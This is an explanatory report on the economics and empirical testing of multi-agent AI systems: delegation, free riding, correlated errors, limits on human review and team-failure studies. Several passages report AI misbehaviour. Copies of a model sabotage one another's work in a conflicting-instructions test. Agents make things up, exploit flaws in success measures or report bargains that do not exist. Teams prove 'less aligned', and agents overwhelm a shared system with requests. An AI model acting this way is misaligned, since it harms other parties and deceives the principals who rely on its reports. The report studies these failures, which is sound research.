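# Directing many AI agents, and competition between agents that serve different principals

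## What it means to direct AI agents and to compete through them

An AI agent is software that acts over many steps towards a goal someone has set. The general-purpose agents that firms now use are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service, observes the outcome and starts again. A person or firm can run one agent or thousands, and agents working for different parties increasingly pursue the same contracts, customers and resources.

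Much of the vocabulary for directing AI agents and competing through them comes from economics. A principal is the party on whose behalf an agent acts. If a small firm that imports desk lamps uses an AI system to write to factories and compare their quotes, the firm is the principal and the AI system is its agent. Delegation means giving an agent a goal and the authority to act on it, as when the firm tells its agent to find a new supplier and lets it place orders of up to $5,000. If there are forty factories to approach, the firm may use a lead agent, which splits the task, assigns the parts to other agents and gathers the results. In this case, the lead agent would assign one agent to each factory and combine the quotes into a ranked list.

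No instruction covers everything the principal wants. "Find the cheapest lamp supplier" leaves out that the lamps must pass safety rules and arrive before winter. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this to a problem economists know from contract law, where the parties can never write down every contingency. They conclude that a principal cannot be sure what an agent is optimising, even if the agent is very good at optimising.

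Once the agent finds a factory, the two sides have to agree on a price. Suppose the importer would pay at most $12 a lamp and the factory would accept no less than $8. At a price of $9, the importer's surplus, or its gain compared with not trading, is $3 a lamp, and the factory's is $1. Other prices between $8 and $12 divide the same $4 differently, and neither side gets any of it if they fail to agree.

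Bargains and purchases also affect people outside them. An externality is an effect of one party's choice on others who had no say in it. For example, if the importer's agents query a freight company's booking site thousands of times an hour, other shippers wait longer.

The best price for the importer depends on what its competitor charges. Suppose two importers sell the same lamp. If both hold their price, each earns $1,000 a week. If one cuts alone, it earns $1,300 and the other earns $500. If both cut, each earns $700. Both cutting is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An importer that went back to the old price by itself would drop from $700 to $500. Both would earn more if they both held their price, but that is not an equilibrium, because either could then gain $300 by cutting alone.

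### One principal with many agents, and many principals with agents of their own

Inside the importer's firm, some agents look for suppliers, some negotiate and some answer customers. They all work for one principal and share its goal, but they can still fail to coordinate. For example, the agent that answers customers might promise delivery within a week when the purchasing agent has booked a slow ship. The firm can, however, read every message, rewrite every instruction and shut down any agent. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance.

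Simple versions of this arrangement already exist. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger team, in which 45 agents received the same instruction to look for security flaws in 15 software projects and shared a forum where they could coordinate.

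When the importer's negotiating agent writes to a factory and the factory's sales agent replies, there are now two principals. Their agents have opposed goals on price but a common interest in reaching a deal, because both principals lose their surplus if the negotiation fails. The importer's agents share fewer interests with a rival importer's agents. Both firms want the same production slot and the same customers, so one firm's gain is often the other's loss. Both would profit if prices stayed high, but their customers do not share that interest. Economists study such situations as delegation games, models in which several principals each act through an agent and the agents' joint actions determine what every principal gets.

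The importer loses most of its control at this boundary because it cannot read the factory agent's instructions or switch that agent off. How much control it keeps depends on where the agents meet. On a trading platform, all parties accept common rules that the platform can enforce, which Reid and colleagues call federated governance. On the open internet there may be no common authority, in which case each side has to check everything for itself.

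A firm can cross the boundary without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with human customers or suppliers becomes a different system when one of them starts using an agent. The importer's customer-service agent, set up to answer shoppers' questions, may end up haggling with a shopper's agent.

Agents that belong to the same firm can also end up competing if the firm gives them contradictory instructions. Anthropic told three copies of one model to translate the same piece of software, each into a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon took the interference for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

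The importer is somewhat ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues concluded from interviews with a selection of firms in mid-2026 that many organisations had several agents but few had deliberately connected them, apart from coding tools that start worker agents for parts of a task. Public-facing agents mostly did narrow jobs under strict limits. Consumers were less cautious, since they don't need a risk department's approval to run an agent at home.

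### How agents differ from hired staff

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents still often need help. OpenAI estimated that in October they finished 46% of research tasks that take a human two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that take four to eight hours, up from 13% (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). The evaluation group METR rates models by the length of the tasks they complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models' abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

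The importer needs weeks to hire a tenth purchasing clerk, but it can start a tenth copy of its purchasing agent in moments and delete all ten copies when the busy season ends. Hadfield and Koh point out that when one agent's work teaches the firm how to do the job better, the firm can copy that improvement to all of its agents, while people have to learn a trade one by one. The firm pays for the computing each extra agent uses, and someone has to spend time checking the agent's work.

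Agents also work fast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that they typically work at several times human speed on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go and need to look up less. The importer can therefore get more quotes in a morning, but a mistake can also pass from agent to agent before a manager has read the first message. Reid and colleagues conclude that firms need limits that operate automatically, because supervision at human pace comes too late. A cap on what an agent may spend in a day is one such limit.

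The comparison is less clear on motivation. Most people dislike work to some degree, and employers spend a good deal on making sure it gets done. Hadfield and Koh suggest that designers could build agents with no tendency to shirk, which would make that kind of monitoring unnecessary. But managers check more than effort. Anthropic says the known weaknesses of agents include making things up and exploiting flaws in how their success is measured. An agent may work all night and still report a bargain that does not exist. The importer can dismiss a dishonest clerk or take him to court, but neither threat does much to deter a program that ends with the task and restarts from the same specification.

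The least familiar difference is that agents that share a model tend to act alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one model at once and asked them to build a game, 18 created a working copy of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. The agents in another group were each asked to create something impressive. More than half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

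This matters most to the importer when the shared habit is a bad one. Ten clerks who read an ambiguous customs rule would probably disagree, which would alert someone to the problem. Ten copies of one agent may all misread it the same way and order the same unsaleable lamps. Mistakes that many agents make together because they share a model, instructions or context are called correlated errors, and adding more copies does not average them out. A rival firm that rents the same model may make the same mistake. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different histories and developers, but it still expects them to be more alike than people are.

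### What each kind of evidence can show

Research on these questions is new, and the models it studies keep changing. Hadfield and Koh wrote in 2025 that there was too little evidence on how even the models then in use behaved, and that findings about one generation might not hold for the next. Anthropic's tests support the second point, since models released within a few months of each other coordinated very differently on the same group project.

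This problem affects theory least. A theorist makes assumptions about what each party wants and knows, then works out what must follow, even for markets that do not exist yet. In a model by Liang that Hadfield and Koh describe, AI "clones" search for a partner on a person's behalf among an unlimited number of other clones. If people differ in enough respects, even small errors in how a clone represents its owner leave the owner worse off than meeting just two people face to face. The result is exact, but it does not show how large the errors of actual agents are.

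In a controlled test, researchers give agents the same task many times and change one thing. Anthropic found this way that telling a team of agents to form a hierarchy under a "CEO" made little difference to its work, whereas the choice of model made a lot. METR calls its own test tasks "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor", because they come with complete instructions and a success criterion that a computer can check. Such tests are therefore a weaker guide to tasks that have neither, such as choosing a trustworthy supplier. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, a job that calls for judgement, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

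The measurements have weaknesses as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The estimated pace of improvement hardly changed, but the task lengths could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark with company records. At 80% reliability, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times those in OpenAI's in-house data and 41 times those in Google's. The exact ratios are only weak evidence because those extrapolations start from a different index of model ability. The direction of the gap is still believable, since METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

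Case reports describe what happened in actual use. One good report proves that something can happen, but even a large collection is weak evidence of how often it happens, because firms write up the striking episodes and not the thousands of routine ones. Cases are also a good source of ideas for tests. For example, Anthropic saw something like the fight over programming languages in a real deployment, then rebuilt it in the laboratory and ran it 120 times for each model to count the outcomes.

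In a simulated market where AI agents are the buyers and sellers, researchers can record every message, change one rule and run the whole market again for less than any comparable experiment with people would cost. Hadfield and Koh recommend such experiments for studying the agents themselves, whereas some economists use language models as stand-ins for human subjects. If simulated buyers tend to take the first offer they receive, the importer has learned something about customers who send an agent to shop, but very little about customers who browse for themselves.

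Researchers who want to learn about people have to include them, either as participants who face agents or as principals whose agents bargain for them, as in an experiment called Project Deal. If the agents are assigned at random, a difference in results comes from the agent and not from the kind of person who would have chosen it. The usual drawback is limited realism, because participants often play for small sums over a short time. A firm whose survival depends on a contract might prepare better or give its agent less freedom.

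Field data come from markets and workplaces where real money is at stake and effects have time to build up. Causes are hard to identify in these data because firms that adopt agents early differ from their competitors in other ways, and prices move for many reasons at once. Records also tend to capture what is easy to count. In 2026, OpenAI's research staff ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures only how long the agents ran rather than their output, so a night spent on a failed experiment counts as much as a night that produced a discovery.

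## Theory: how one principal can direct many agents

Economists developed the theory of directing many agents when all the agents were people. An employer cannot watch everyone, so it has to choose how to pay its staff and whose work to check. Some of the results hold only because people want money and dislike effort, but others follow from what a principal can observe and how much time it has, so they also apply to software agents.

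### When only the joint result is visible

Suppose two clerks at the lamp importer work on the same deals and split the profit equally. One more hour of work by either clerk brings in $30, and neither would give up an hour of free time for less than $20. The extra hour is worth working because $30 is more than $20. But the clerk who works it would receive only $15, so neither clerk works the extra hour.

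Economists call this free riding. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no sharing rule makes everyone work efficiently if nobody can observe individual effort and the team shares out everything it earns.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on Holmstrom's article, gives the proof. Effort is efficient when each member's last bit of work adds as much to the team's output as it costs that member. A member will work that much only if his pay rises by a dollar for every dollar of added output. In a team of ten, total pay would have to rise by ten dollars for each added dollar of output, but there is only one dollar to share. This argument covers only smooth sharing rules. In the general proof, no one can tell from a fall in output who slacked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. Those cuts add up to more than the output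 lost, which is impossible if the team always pays out exactly what it earns.

The problem can be solved if some of the money can go to someone outside the team. Each member gets a bonus larger than the cost of his effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. A member who slacks while the others work then loses his own bonus. Someone outside the team has to keep the proceeds when the team misses the target, and Holmstrom saw this as the principal's role. This is one reason a firm with an outside owner may do better than a partnership.

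AI agents draw no wages and have no free time to protect, so the importer does not need a sharing rule for its software. But it still has to find out which agent caused a result. If the lamps arrive late, the fault may lie with the agent that ranked the factories, the one that agreed the delivery date or the one that booked the ship. The importer can read all their messages, and it can run the job again with one agent changed, which no employer can do with people. Both checks take time or computing power. Hadfield and Koh add that agents might cheat in ways people cannot detect, and that other AI agents might be better at catching this.

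Developers face a similar difficulty when they train agents as a team, because a joint score does not show which agent earned it. Agents trained together also easily settle into working independently instead of dividing the labour, according to a report from OpenAI researchers relayed in *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026).

### Comparing agents with one another

An employer that cannot measure effort can compare workers' results, which is called relative performance evaluation. If ten clerks sell lamps in ten similar districts, a recession lowers sales in all of them, so a clerk's rank is a better guide to his effort than his sales are. Holmstrom concluded that such comparisons are useful only for the information they provide, and that rivalry has no value of its own.

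A tournament is the simplest version. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1979) modelled two workers whose output is the sum of skill and luck. The one with the higher output wins a larger prize, however narrow the margin. Suppose an extra unit of skill is worth $100 to the firm and raises a worker's chance of winning by two percentage points. A gap of $5,000 between the prizes makes that unit worth $100 to the worker too, so he acquires skill as long as it costs less than it is worth to the firm. If luck matters more, so that the same unit adds only one percentage point, the gap has to be $10,000.

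Paying workers for each unit of output would produce the same investment as a tournament, as long as they do not mind risk. Lazear and Rosen therefore expected firms to use tournaments where rank is easier to observe than output. They suggested that tournaments explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president.

A prize does not give software a reason to acquire skill. Schneier and Sanders (2026) recall in *AI & Humans* that early users of ChatGPT found it seemed to perform better when they offered it a cash tip. Such an offer is a way of wording instructions, however, and costs the user nothing. The importer can still learn from a contest which agent to use.

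How much a principal learns from a competition between agents depends on who competes. Each result reflects the difficulty of the task, the ability of the agent and luck. If two different agents do the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the difference between their results reflects ability and luck. If two copies of one model do it with the same instructions, ability cancels out too, leaving only luck. *Collective vs. Relative Performance Evaluation with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2024) describes a related problem among people who work hard to build a reputation. Ranking them against each other can filter out the talents they have in common, which weakens their incentive to work.

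A contest between copies can still produce a better draft if someone can tell which draft is best. But if ten copies compete, the winner may have misread the customs rule just as the other nine did. The importer learns more by assigning the same forty factories to two different models, or to one model with two sets of instructions.

### Why a hundred answers can be worth about three

The effect of shared mistakes can be calculated. Suppose the importer asks n copies of an agent to estimate the cost of bringing a lamp into the country, then averages their estimates. Each estimate's error has variance s², which is its average squared size. Any two errors have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

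The variance of the sum of n errors has two parts. The errors' own variances contribute n·s². Each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of different errors adds another r·s². Dividing the sum by n to get an average divides the variance by n², so

variance of the average = s²(1 + (n−1)r)/n = r·s² + (1−r)s²/n.

Extra copies shrink only the last term. The variance never falls below r·s², however many copies the importer runs.

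With 100 copies and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 0.307·s², about the same as with 3.3 independent answers. If the errors were unrelated, it would be 0.01·s². If a single estimate is typically off by $1, the average of a hundred is off by about 55 cents, rather than the 10 cents expected with unrelated errors. Ten copies would bring the error down to 61 cents, so the other ninety remove only about 5 cents more.

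Using different models helps more than adding copies of the same one. Suppose half of the hundred estimates come from a second, equally accurate model, and that errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each model but only 0.1 between the two. The variance falls to 0.207·s² and the typical error to 45 cents. These correlations are only examples, and the true values vary by task. To measure them, the importer has to test the models on questions whose answers it already knows, because copies can agree by all making the same mistake.

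Copies of an agent also share weaknesses, even when they do different jobs. Imas and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary firm that needs both coding and writing. Its coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and its writers score the reverse. The firm's productivity is the harmonic mean of its average skills, which a single weak skill lowers sharply. A team of only coders has a productivity of 1.8, whatever its size, while an equal mix of coders and writers has a productivity of 5. An AI agent that scores 3 at both skills would be more productive than any of these people working alone, but a firm made up only of its copies would still have a productivity of 3, less than a mixed team of the same size.

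### How many agents one person can check

Even good agents need some checking, and a person has limited time to do it. If each agent returns an item every T hours and each item takes t hours to check, n agents create nt/T hours of checking work per hour. One person can do at most one hour of checking per hour, so n can be at most T/t. If an agent needs two hours for an item and a person needs ten minutes to check it, the limit is 12 agents.

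The limit drops to four if the agents run day and night while the reviewer works eight hours. Faster agents also lower the limit. If each agent needs only one hour per item and works the same hours as the reviewer, one person can keep up with six agents, still checking six items an hour. In practice, the limit is lower because items arrive unevenly and a reviewer with no slack soon has a backlog.

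The usual way to raise the limit is to check only the exceptions. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explained why firms of people do this. Knowledge is expensive to acquire, so teaching every worker to solve rare problems would be wasteful. Production workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who spend all their time on problems that others could not solve. Very rare problems may go up several levels, and each level has fewer people than the one below.

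*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) gives the manager's time limit in a form that fits the importer's reviewer. If only a share p of the items needs attention, the limit rises from T/t to T/(t·p). When one item in ten needs attention, the limit rises from 12 agents to 120. A lead agent can have the same effect by combining several agents' work into one report. The table shows how much the limit depends on the details when each agent returns an item every two hours.

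| What the person checks | Checking time per agent every two hours | Most agents one person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Every item, 10 minutes each | 10 minutes | 12 |
| One item in ten, 10 minutes each | 1 minute | 120 |
| One item in ten, but hard cases that take 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 40 |
| The same hard cases, plus 5% of the other items at 10 minutes each | 3.45 minutes | 34 |
| One report from a lead agent for every ten agents, 30 minutes each | 3 minutes | 40 |
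| The same report, but with all ten items checked again | 10 minutes | 12 |

A lead agent therefore helps only if its report takes less time to check than the items that went into it. That is plausible for a ranked list of quotes when the lead agent has already caught the arithmetic mistakes. It is less plausible when the mistakes are errors of judgement, particularly if the lead agent runs on the same model as the other agents and tends to overlook the same things.

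Checking by exception can miss mistakes because an AI agent may return a wrong answer without flagging it. Workers in Garicano's model, by contrast, know when they cannot solve a problem. At the limit of 120 agents, 60 items come in every hour and 54 of them go out without the principal seeing them. If 2% of those are wrong, about one mistake an hour reaches a factory or a customer.

Errors of this kind can change the shape of a firm. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) adds them to a Garicano-style model in which workers use AI and experts help with the problems that remain. When AI makes workers only slightly faster, a firm adopts it only once the AI's error rate is fairly low. As the error rate falls further, the firm employs less knowledgeable workers. Better AI can mean more supervision for a time, because the number of workers each expert can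 support shrinks before it grows.

AI can also make each check quicker, for example by summarising the evidence. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) considers the case where AI cannot speed up part of the work. Some decisions, such as whether a newspaper should print a contested story, are hard to reverse and cannot easily be tried out first. If each worker takes up at least a share f of the manager's time with such decisions, the manager can never direct more than 1/f workers, however good the AI becomes. In the importer's case, if two of the ten minutes are judgement of this kind, the limit can rise from 12 agents to at most 60.

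Nobody has measured how large that remainder is. Farach cites a benchmark in which models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21.0% when it would emerge only after much more work. That is a reason to keep people involved in such choices, but it does not show how many minutes of human time the choices need. Farach's model describes managers of people, and Farach says applying it to someone who supervises AI agents would need a separate test.

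### Whether cheaper direction makes firms larger

If one person can direct more agents, the people who direct them best may run much larger firms. *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (Lucas, 1978) explains firm size by differences in managerial talent. In a common version of the model, a manager of talent a who directs n workers produces a·n^θ, where θ is below 1 because each additional worker leaves the manager less attention for the others. The manager hires until another worker would add less than the wage w, which gives a firm of (aθ/w)^(1/(1−θ)) workers.

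When θ is higher, a manager's attention stretches further, so talent has a larger effect on firm size. A manager with twice the talent runs a firm four times the size at θ = 0.5 and 32 times the size at θ = 0.8. Wages rise as the best managers compete for workers, and the weakest managers close their firms and become workers. *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings* (Rosen, 1982) reached a similar result for firms with several levels, where a good decision at the top improves the work of everyone below.

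With θ = 0.5, halving the price of an agent makes every firm in the formula four times as large, so the ratio between the big importer's size and the small one's stays the same. That ratio grows only if agents become easier to direct. Talent here could include anything that makes a principal's decisions more valuable, such as better judgement or a known brand.

In Farach's model, such a lead may not last. If all managers need the same minimum time per worker, the most skilled ones pull ahead as AI improves, but the others eventually reach the same limit. The gap is permanent only if some managers need less time than others for the decisions that AI cannot speed up.

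Imas and colleagues at Google DeepMind separate skill at tasks from skill at coordination. In their numerical example, output per worker rises at first as a firm grows, because workers can specialise, and later falls, because they have to keep track of more colleagues. Output per worker peaks at a firm size of 1.75/(1−c) − 1, where c measures how well the workers coordinate. The peak is at six workers when c = 0.75 and at about 57 when c = 0.97. If c exceeds 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

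Skill at tasks does not appear in that formula. AI agents that write better code raise output in firms of every size, so they give no firm a reason to grow. They can make firms smaller, since fewer agents can supply a limited market. If AI agents coordinate well enough to push c above 1, a single giant firm takes over any market large enough to absorb its output, while people keep some of the work in small markets. Imas and colleagues chose the equation for convenience and do not offer it as a forecast. They consider today's agents poor at coordination, which fits an economy with lean start-ups and flatter firms but few new giants.

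Their giant firm consists only of AI agents, so human reviewers' time doesn't limit it. If a person must check a fixed share of the work, a firm with ten times as many agents needs ten times as many reviewers. It can hire them, as Farach notes, so the review limit raises its costs without capping its size. But the cost of checking per agent doesn't fall as the firm grows.

Another argument is that cheap agents favour small firms. *The Headless Firm* (2026) starts from Williamson's older model, in which information degrades at each level of a hierarchy. If 90% of an instruction's intent survives each level, 66% is left after four levels. If AI raised the 90% to 98%, 92% would be left, and firms could add levels and grow. But general AI models improve faster than a single firm can improve its own version, so a large firm's spending on in-house AI soon loses its value. A small firm can rent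 the latest model without that investment. *The Headless Firm* concludes that firm sizes will split, depending on how quickly an industry's knowledge goes out of date.

Hadfield and Koh describe an opposing force. Agents generate data as they work, and a firm can use it to improve them, so the firm with the most agents may learn fastest. Suppose the importer's rival has records of 10,000 past negotiations. If the records show what particular factories will accept, they will probably still be an advantage when next year's model comes out, but probably not if they only help an agent learn to haggle.

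Small firms may also lose an advantage they have had with human staff. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams can use more efficient pay contracts than large ones when the employer sees only each team's joint output. If a firm's AI agents do not slack, it does not have this reason to stay small.

The data so far cover the number of management levels more than the size of firms. Farach cites a study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 American public companies, which cut levels of management after they adopted AI. Firms with fewer levels could end up smaller or larger, because a company that needs fewer managers for its present work can either shrink or use the same managers to run a larger business.

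## Tests and case reports: agent teams working for one principal

A principal has to decide whether a job needs more than one agent. Several agents can work on different parts of a job at once, but they have to tell one another what they have found, and a short message leaves out much of what its sender knew. Whether the benefit of working in parallel outweighs these drawbacks depends mostly on the job.

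### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave six sets of tasks to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of team. Agents in an independent team worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results. Agents in a decentralised team debated with one another. A hybrid team had a lead agent but also let the other agents exchange some messages directly. One model was no longer available for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and single-agent or team arrangement.

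Every combination had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so the members of a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied enormously between tasks. The table shows approximate success rates.

| Task | Single agent | Team with a lead agent | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
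| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Running a computer by text commands | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Routine office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Financial analysis gained most because it divides easily into separate tasks. One agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third studied its operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one at a time and covered less material.

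The Minecraft tasks cannot be usefully divided among agents. To craft a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of stone onto a grid and crafts the wall. A single agent did this in three turns. In a team with a lead agent, one member researched the recipe and another checked the inventory, although any agent could see both at once. The team used much of its budget on messages about the task.

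Teams also helped less where a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a success rate of about 45%, above which extra agents tend to hurt more than they help. This is only a rough guide. Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents at office tasks (66% against 63%), even though the single agents were already above the threshold, and the statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker when the analysis accounts for there being only six sets of tasks. The software and text-command tests used just 20 tasks each, so differences of a few points in those rows mean little. Even so, a formula based on the task, the model and the coordination overhead picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of cases not used to fit it, compared with 20% for random choice.

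The equal budgets make this a fair test of organisation. A single agent took about 7 turns of reasoning per task, a team with a lead agent took 28 and a hybrid team took 44. Because the budget was fixed, the teams' conversation left less computing for the work. But a firm can buy more computing, and an importer with a deadline may be willing to pay for both the conversation and the work. The tests did not measure how well a team with a larger budget would do.

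The paper's error amplification figures, 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for teams with a lead agent, estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. Measured by the share of tasks that failed, errors were amplified only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

In theory, adding a different model helps a team more than adding another copy of the same one, provided that the two are equally accurate. Kim and colleagues mixed models of different strengths on the web-search tasks. Mixed teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model, while mixed decentralised teams scored 2 points higher. A weaker model can therefore harm a team more than its independence helps. If a principal has to mix models, the results favour a weaker lead agent directing stronger models, since the reverse arrangement did worse with the models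 of all three companies.

A team of copies has to meet a stricter test, because one agent may be able to play every role. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, a single agent taking on each role in turn produces the same results, with the same probabilities, as a team whose members run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and tools.

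A single agent can also do the team's work with less computation. Suppose five roles each add 2,000 words to a shared record, and every agent has to process the whole record up to that point. Five separate agents process 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 words, or 30,000 in total. A single agent that stores its earlier computations processes each word only once, or 10,000 in total. The saving disappears if the roles have no material in common.

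*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes experiments on agent teams, in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat the teams at a much lower cost. But a single agent cannot match the speed of several working in parallel. If the importer needs forty quotes by noon, holding forty conversations at once is useful even if each one is no better than before.

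Success rates also leave out how a team gets its results. *Worse Together*, by Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), cites a study of simulated consulting and software firms by Shen and colleagues. Teams of agents were more effective than individual agents but less aligned, which generally means that their behaviour matches people's intentions less closely. A principal that compared only finished work would prefer the team and might overlook this difference.

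### How teams go wrong

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, read the records of more than 200 runs by seven openly available multi-agent systems. Six failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks, but only two of those were tested on the same tasks, so the rates cannot be used to rank all six. Three annotators at first agreed only weakly on what had gone wrong, but after they revised their definitions, their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

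The study found 14 types of failure. About 42% of the failures involved how people had designed the system or specified the task, as when an agent repeated finished steps or did not know when to stop. Another 37% arose between agents, when one failed to ask for clarification or ignored what another had told it. The remaining 21% were failures in checking the work, including runs that stopped too early. The group later extended its analysis to more than 1,600 runs and kept the same broad scheme.

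Some of these failures would also happen to an agent working alone, so the percentages do not measure the harm that teamwork does. But the authors suspect that better models alone will not solve the problem, because even organisations of capable people fail if they are badly structured. Changes to roles and structure improved the results of one simulated software company by 15.6%, which still left it unreliable. The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now old models, so the failure rates are out of date.

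Discussion between agents can introduce new mistakes. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues classified 3,211 failed discussions on subjects including medicine, coding and finance. Most failed because the agents did a poor job of settling on an answer or did not recover from an error. Many of the problems appeared only after the agents saw one another's answers. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often discussion corrected a wrong answer.

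A test by Anthropic shows how a group can do worse than its members' combined knowledge would allow. Suppose four of the importer's agents must choose between two factories. All four know that the first is cheap and close to a port. Each also knows one drawback of it that the others don't, and together these drawbacks make the second factory the better choice. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile.

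Anthropic ran 400 discussions of this kind with each model, on decisions such as hiring and buying property. Groups of four agents running on Mythos 5 voted for the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the evidence that all the agents shared favored the worse option. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. If the facts fit into one agent's working memory, the importer would therefore do better to collect them there than to have several agents discuss them. Pitre and colleagues recommend that teams preserve minority views and check again for errors before settling on an answer.

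An agent can also trust its colleagues too much, which is especially dangerous for a lead agent that relies on their reports. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped enough to expose the liar. When the lies became frequent, agents on Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while agents on the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Telling agents to be more sceptical would not solve both problems, because a hidden profile requires them to believe a lone dissenter.

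Copies of a model may make the same mistake without discussing it. Anthropic's agents had already given their code and stories identical names by coincidence, and in other tests this similarity caused problems. In one, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They chose the same tactic, asking for access about 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

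The same thing happened in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does. Although the agents could talk to one another, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment. Correlated behaviour can exhaust a resource that agents share, as well as make an average less accurate.

### What larger teams add

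Comparing a team fairly with separate agents is harder when there are dozens of agents. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, the 45 agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while independent agents using the same model found 21.

The difference in method accounts for much of that gap. The team processed 27 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and the independent agents processed 6.5 million. The team found 9.9 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found 3.2. But the independent agents were told to search only the core parts of each project, and about half of the team's findings were outside those parts. In the core parts alone, the team found roughly 5 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents'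 rate.

Even that comparison is imperfect. It counts tokens the team used outside the core, which puts the team at a disadvantage, but the team could also leave code that looked unpromising, while the independent agents had to stay where they were. The two searches had only 12 findings in common, so the much larger one missed nine of the 21, and running both would have found more than either did alone.

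Being free to choose where to look probably helped the team. Its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such teams to outdo uncoordinated search in future. The model also made a large difference, since a team running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

A search suits a team because one agent's failure does not spoil another's work. Anthropic tested a task whose parts depend on one another by asking teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Some teams were told only to work together, some had to form groups for programming, art and testing, and some had a chief executive agent that assigned the work. How the teams were organized made little difference. All the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, their controls were incomprehensible and they were very hard to learn.

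The teams differed more in how they handled shared code. An agent changes the common version by submitting a proposal, which takes effect only once someone merges it. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 teams submitted 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 teams submitted 980, but they merged few because the proposals often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of theirs, largely because their agents avoided editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 teams worked on the same files and still merged most of their proposals.

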